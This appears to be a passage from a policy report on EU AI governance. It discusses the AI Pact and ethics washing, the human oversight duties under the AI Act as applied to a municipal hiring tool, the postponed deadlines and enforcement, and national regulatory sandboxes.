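The centre's profile lists Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, among the companies in the initiative, alongside OpenAI, Microsoft, Aleph Alpha and Infosys. The other four are on the Commission's list of signatories, but Anthropic was not on it in July 2026. The Independent's *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* had already named Anthropic among the companies that did not sign in 2024, along with Apple, Meta and TikTok. Anthropic may have joined the wider network, or it may have signed recently, since the Commission warns that new signatories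 can take time to appear on its list, but an error in the profile is at least as likely.

Neither Cambridge page includes his opinion of voluntary pledges, and his European AI Office slides mention only the Pact's webinars.

### Telling commitment from ethics washing

Metzinger's charge of ethics washing, made against the expert group's guidelines, fits company pledges at least as well. A company gets credit on the day it signs, while any burden of keeping the pledge comes later, out of public view. The Commission offers signatories more "visibility and credibility" for their safeguards. Companies have continued to make such pledges since the AI Act became law. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) covers an American accord that is "morally binding". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six weeks later OpenAI,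 Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms for AI, and that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the text lacked enforcement power.

In 2019, Google announced an outside council to advise on its AI principles, then dissolved it nine days later after protests about its membership. The council would have been weak even if it had survived, because its unpaid members were to meet four times a year and Google's developers could ignore their advice.

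Scholars of ethics washing have since borrowed a test from organisation theory to tell a serious ethics office from a symbolic one. In 1971 David Hickson and colleagues argued that a department has power if it copes with uncertainty for other departments, is hard to replace, and does work so central that the organisation would soon suffer without it. An outsider can apply this to an ethics office by asking whether it can refuse a project and has ever done so, whether developers follow its requirements, and what would go wrong for the company if it closed. On this view, a company that advertises its ethics owes people answers to these questions. If it doesn't give them, that is a reason to suspect the office is symbolic, though it doesn't prove it.

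An office that passes the test has real power, but it may still be too small for the company it oversees, waive its own rules when a deadline is close, or help managers hide misconduct.

By this standard, a committee that approves is worth more than one that advises. Riaan Dreyer of Islandsbanki, an Icelandic bank, told Accenture that the bank has a model committee that assesses and approves generative AI tools. If staff can't use a tool without that approval, the committee has power. Nordea's committee approves the guidelines, but in individual cases it advises and hears dilemmas, so its power depends on whether the business areas have to follow its advice.

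The scholars designed the test for offices inside companies, and this report extends it to the AI Pact. The Pact helps companies with their uncertainty about exactly how authorities will read the AI Act, and the AI Office's seven webinars drew more than 36,000 views. The Pact is also hard to replace in one respect, because law firms can sell advice about the Act but can't speak for the AI Office. It fails on centrality, because no signatory would have to withdraw or change a product if the Commission closed it. Nobody in the Pact can refuse a project, and the companies write their own reports.

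The Pact helps companies prepare for the AI Act reasonably well but constrains them very little. Accusing a signatory of ethics washing would require evidence that its conduct fell short of what it advertised, and the Commission's totals can't show whether any particular company's did. Publishing the 105 reports in full, with company names, would be an inexpensive improvement.

Some critics go further and conclude that talk of ethics is itself the problem. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, calls this "ethics bashing" and thinks it repeats the companies' mistake of reducing ethics to products such as boards, codes and self-regulation schemes, which companies show off and critics sneer at. She also rejects the idea that moral philosophy competes with politics and organising, or that it is too remote from practical problems to matter. She sees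 ethics as a way to inquire into any practice, including self-regulation, and to compare policies.

Her defence applies to moral reasoning, not to weak pledges, so a person can agree with all of it and still think the AI Pact toothless. It does explain what would be missing if companies and their critics argued only about compliance. The municipality with the care-home vacancies could keep all its promises by mapping its ranking model as high-risk, training its recruiters and telling the union, without asking whether a model should be ranking these applicants at all.

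## From principles to enforceable rules

If the municipality goes ahead with its ranking model for hiring, somebody has to oversee it. Both the EU guidelines and the AI Act require human oversight, so the model is an example of what changes when a principle becomes law.

### Human oversight of the hiring tool

The EU guidelines list human agency and oversight first among their seven requirements. Oversight could mean that a person can step in at every decision, monitors the system while it runs, or decides whether to use it at all. The less oversight people had, the more testing the expert group wanted. In 2019, a municipality could have learned from the guidelines what to consider, but no authority would have objected if it had let a recruiter glance at the top ten names and called that oversight.

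The AI Act divides the work between the provider, here the company that develops and sells the tool, and the deployer, the municipality that uses it. Under Article 14, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must supply a tool that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its results and stay aware of **automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For example, the provider might show the model's confidence score for each applicant and let the recruiter move people up the list.

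According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the municipality, as the deployer, must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants about the tool and, as a public authority, register its use in an EU database.

These duties are much firmer than the guidelines, but they leave open how much oversight is enough. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act concentrates on providers and so deals poorly with design and context as causes of the bias. The hiring tool example supports their argument. A recruiter with 300 applications and one free afternoon can know all about automation bias and still follow the ranking because she has no time to do anything else, which the vendor can't fix. Laux and Ruschemeier also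 expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. An inspector can check that the recruiter took a course, but not what she was thinking when she rejected someone. Checking how often she departed from the ranking would be more useful, if the logs record it.

Technical standards were supposed to fill in such details. The Commission requested them in ten areas, including human oversight, and Moltzau's European AI Office slides listed August 2025 as the expected publication date, which the standards bodies missed. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), countries can also go further than the Act to protect workers. Collective agreements can too, so a union could try to negotiate a minimum time per application.

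The law has settled one conflict that the expert group left to each organisation, between testing for bias and protecting personal data. Since the 2026 amendments, deployers may in exceptional cases use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to detect and correct serious bias, if no other data would do and they delete it afterwards. The amendments don't require the municipality to test for bias.

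### The dates now in force

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments postponing them entered into force six days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late standards and countries' delays in setting up their authorities.

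For a hiring tool, the date also depends on when the vendor first sold it and to whom.

| Situation | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| The tool first goes on sale on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| The tool was on sale earlier and is intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| The tool was on sale earlier and only private employers use it | Only if the design changes significantly |

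The exemption for older tools covers every copy of the same type and model. A vendor who sells one copy to a private care company in November 2027 can keep selling that design to others for years without meeting the new requirements. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, which conflicts with the law's safety purpose.

Other changes take effect sooner. From 2 December 2026, the amendments ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban includes general image tools that lack reasonable safeguards. The lawmakers also softened the duty on AI literacy, so employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Once Article 26 applies, the municipality will still need a competent person to oversee the ranking.

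### Who can check, and what a breach can cost

Under the Act, the vendor of a hiring tool assesses the tool itself and declares that it conforms before selling it. Among the sensitive uses the Act lists, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. This is uncomfortably close to the expert group's voluntary checklist, except that an authority can later demand the paperwork and punish a vendor whose tool does not comply.

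After the sale, the national market surveillance authority supervises both the vendor and the municipality. A rejected applicant can complain to that authority, and a body that enforces equality law can obtain documents through it. If the vendor built the tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises the vendor instead, while the national authority continues to supervise the municipality. Complaints about a misleading interface and about a hurried recruiter would then fall under different authorities.

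The Act allows fines for breaches of these duties of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. Each country decides whether and how much its authorities can fine public bodies, so in some places the municipality may face little more than an order to correct the breach.

The amendments gave the AI Office detailed powers over the AI systems it supervises. The AI Pact contains nothing comparable for its signatories. The office can demand information, inspect premises, impose fines and add daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. If a company under investigation offers commitments, the office can make them binding and punish the company for breaking them. The office must publish these decisions and name the company.

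The office needs staff to use these powers. The European Parliament and Council require "adequate resources" for it, but subject to the normal budget procedure, so they set no sum or headcount. They also ask for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Moltzau's career shows why permanent staff matter, since he was on loan from Norway and has returned there.

Until the high-risk duties apply, an applicant who thinks the ranking treated her unfairly has to rely mainly on older laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

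### Moltzau's case for a unit that does not fine

In his submission to the Norwegian government, Moltzau asked for a national unit to coordinate AI in the public sector "immediately". It would support projects and help public bodies learn from one another. He also wanted public bodies to share algorithms as they share data, and pointed to Hugging Face, a platform where developers had by then published 417,435 models. He argued that a state that claims to work for transparency must at least try to create a culture of sharing and a public discussion of how people make choices with algorithms.

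He wrote that the unit cannot be responsible for issuing fines while it also helps projects. He gave no reasons, but there are at least two. Suppose the municipality discovers during a trial that its model ranks applicants over 55 lower. It would call an office that can only help much sooner than one that might fine it. An office that does both may also have to judge a system built on its own advice, and it would be reluctant to find that the advice was bad.

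Help without sanctions may change little, since the public bodies that most need advice may be the least likely to ask for it. The data in Moltzau's own map of government AI projects, for example, goes out of date quickly, probably in part because an agency loses nothing by not updating its entry. The AI Act instead makes registration mandatory, although only for high-risk systems.

Sharing algorithms has a similar weakness. Developers who publish on Hugging Face can gain users and a reputation, whereas a municipality that publishes its hiring model can mostly expect awkward questions. Sharing is still desirable because it would let outsiders find faults in the model. But another municipality might also adopt the model without testing it and so copy the first one's hiring habits.

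The objection doesn't defeat Moltzau's proposal, because he ruled out only fines imposed by this unit. The separation works if another authority can impose fines and the unit's clients know this. Norway has since set up a roughly similar separation. KI Norge, where he now works, is part of Digdir, while the government chose the communications authority, Nkom, to coordinate supervision. There is no evidence that his submission led to this.

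The EU has mostly combined the roles. Deirdre Ahern, a law scholar at Trinity College Dublin, writes in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) that countries are expected under the Act to promote innovation and guide companies while also supervising them and enforcing the rules. Spain runs its sandbox inside its AI supervisor, AESIA, and the AI Office can now set up a sandbox for the same systems over which it can impose fines. The Act gives companies in a sandbox some protection from fines instead of assigning the roles to separate organisations.

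### A sandbox from application to exit report

The Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, and the amendments moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The detailed procedure is in a draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), which the European Commission opened for comment until January 2026. The final version may differ, because the Commission was still working on the rules in late May, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), and the July amendments require the rules to cover governance as well.

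Under the draft, the hiring tool's vendor could apply together with the municipality if the tool was not yet on the market or was about to change substantially. The authority would consider whether the project raises a real legal difficulty, what regulators could learn from it, whether it serves the public interest, and how mature and innovative the tool is. It would have three months to decide, and a rejected applicant could appeal. Small companies would get priority and normally pay nothing.

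The vendor and the authority would then agree on a sandbox plan with an end date, the legal requirements they want to examine and safeguards against the likely risks. The plan for the hiring tool might have recruiters rank old applications with and without the model, to see how often they accept a bad suggestion. The data protection authority would take part because the applications contain personal data. If a serious risk to applicants' rights emerged that nobody could reduce, the authority could stop the test and would have to tell the AI Office.

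At the end, the vendor would receive written proof of what it did and which legal requirements the authority evaluated. Within two months it would get an exit report on the legal problems, how the participants resolved them, any serious incidents and the lessons for others. The authority could publish key findings that were not confidential, but it would need the vendor's agreement to publish the full report.

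A vendor that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the AI Act for what happens in the sandbox. Other laws still apply, and the vendor remains liable for damage if the test harms an applicant. Supervisors must take the exit report "positively into account", but the vendor still has to show that the tool conforms.

These limits seem right to me as far as applicants are concerned, because they did not choose to take part in an experiment.

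### Moltzau's part in the sandbox rules

According to the Centre for Science and Policy, Moltzau leads work on sandboxes at the AI Office and coordinates the sandbox subgroup of the AI Board, where EU countries coordinate how they apply the Act. That subgroup helps the Commission develop the implementing rules, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. He therefore had a role in the process that led to the draft, but there is no record of which provisions, if any, he shaped.

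The AI Office slides with his name on them attribute Spain's lead to years of talks with the Commission, success in attracting companies from different fields, and a willingness to share its progress in the subgroup.

Two of the questions he took to Cambridge in 2025 were about sandboxes. He asked how they could become more inclusive and learn from "the global majority", a term for people outside the West, without repeating past exploitation through technology. He also asked how they relate to other AI policies in different countries. The Commission's draft does little to make sandboxes more inclusive, since it would require companies without an office in the EU to pay a fee and appoint a representative.

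### Will sandboxes work?

The expert group behind the EU guidelines recommended sandboxes in 2019, before the Act, as a way to promote innovation without unacceptable risks. Supporters cite the British financial regulator's sandbox, whose participants went on to raise significantly more capital than comparable firms, according to a study described in The Regulatory Review. They also expect regulators to write better rules after watching real systems. This second argument is stronger, because investors' interest in the companies doesn't show that customers were any safer.

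Ahern supports sandboxes in principle but doubts that countries have the capacity to run them. A sandbox needs people who understand the technology, the Act and fundamental rights, and who work closely with each participant. When she surveyed countries' preparations in June 2025, only Spain had a working sandbox, and 16 of the 27 members had no detailed public plans. Nearly a year later, Spain's was still the only one in operation.

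She is also concerned about coordination. If one authority accepts a recruiter who skims the list and another requires the recruiter to read every application, vendors have a reason to choose the first. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) gives the same warning. Common rules should help, but the Commission also wants countries to recognise one another's sandbox results, so a report from a lenient authority could help a vendor in the other countries too.

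Ahern's last doubt is whether companies will want to take part in a sandbox. They would have to show trade secrets to an authority that may also deal with their competitors, and might reveal how far they are from complying. In return they get no relaxation of the rules, and no presumption that their system conforms, which companies do get if they apply the official standards, once these exist. She expects large firms with good lawyers to prefer the standards, and small firms to have more use for a sandbox.

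Spain's experience is more encouraging. Its first call drew 44 applications in about a month, which shows some demand, though this was a single pilot at a time when companies had no finished standards to follow. The authorities chose 12, including a tool that checks job applications against the requirements of the post, much like the municipality's. Spain also planned to publish the technical guides prepared in its sandbox, and AESIA now has a guide to human oversight under Article 14. Such guides could help many vendors who never enter a sandbox, and that may be the best argument for running a sandbox.

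Most hiring vendors will probably get no help from a sandbox before the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027. A country may open its sandbox as late as four months before that date. Under the draft, the authority could then take three months to choose participants and two more to write the exit report. A vendor that applied on the first day might therefore still be waiting for its report when the duties begin, even if the testing took no time.
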